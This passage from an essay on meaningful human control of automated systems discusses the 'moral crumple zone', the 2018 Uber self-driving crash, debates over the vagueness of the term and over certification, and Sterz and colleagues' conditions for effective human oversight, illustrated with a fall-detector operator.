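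The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about what happens to the overseer. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human who approves an agent's actions in a rush can become a "liability sink," which is the same danger.

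A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits the description. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

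The driver was at fault, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, a task people do badly, and had removed a safeguard that might have compensated. The tracing condition and the property that matches responsibility to ability both address this problem, because under them the company's decisions would count as well as the driver's. However, they are standards for designing systems, and a prosecutor does not have to follow them.

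Many critics object that "meaningful" is too vague. The vagueness helped in diplomacy, because states that disagreed about almost everything else could support the phrase. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable", which courts make more precise case by case. But courts can do this only when somebody brings them cases, and few people can sue over a targeting decision. Until courts clarify the term, every developer can describe its product as under meaningful human control.

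Some defenses of meaningful human control make this worse. The engineer Mary Cummings has argued that, because people make so many mistakes with automation, it would be better to certify systems that outperform humans at a task than to insist on human control. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of meaningful human control, because the certifier is a person in the chain of responsibility. The reply has some merit, as the airbag shows. But if signing a certificate counts as control, it is hard to think of a commercial product that lacks it, and the phrase no longer indicates whether a person can intervene.

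In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues offer a more testable standard and use it to interpret Article 14. They argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. People may disagree about what counts as "enough", but an inspector could check for each condition in a particular workplace.

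The operator who answers the fall detector's alarms has causal power if she can send help and not just make a note. She has access to the relevant information if she can see or speak to the resident, and has time to do so. If 480 alarms arrive in an eight-hour shift, she has one minute for each, which may not be enough if the resident is slow to reach the phone. Self-control depends partly on staffing, because an operator in the eleventh hour of a night shift may no longer be able to concentrate. Her intentions depend partly on her employer. If it pays her a bonus for every alarm she closes without sending an ambulance, she has an incentive to believe a resident who says she is fine but is still on the floor.
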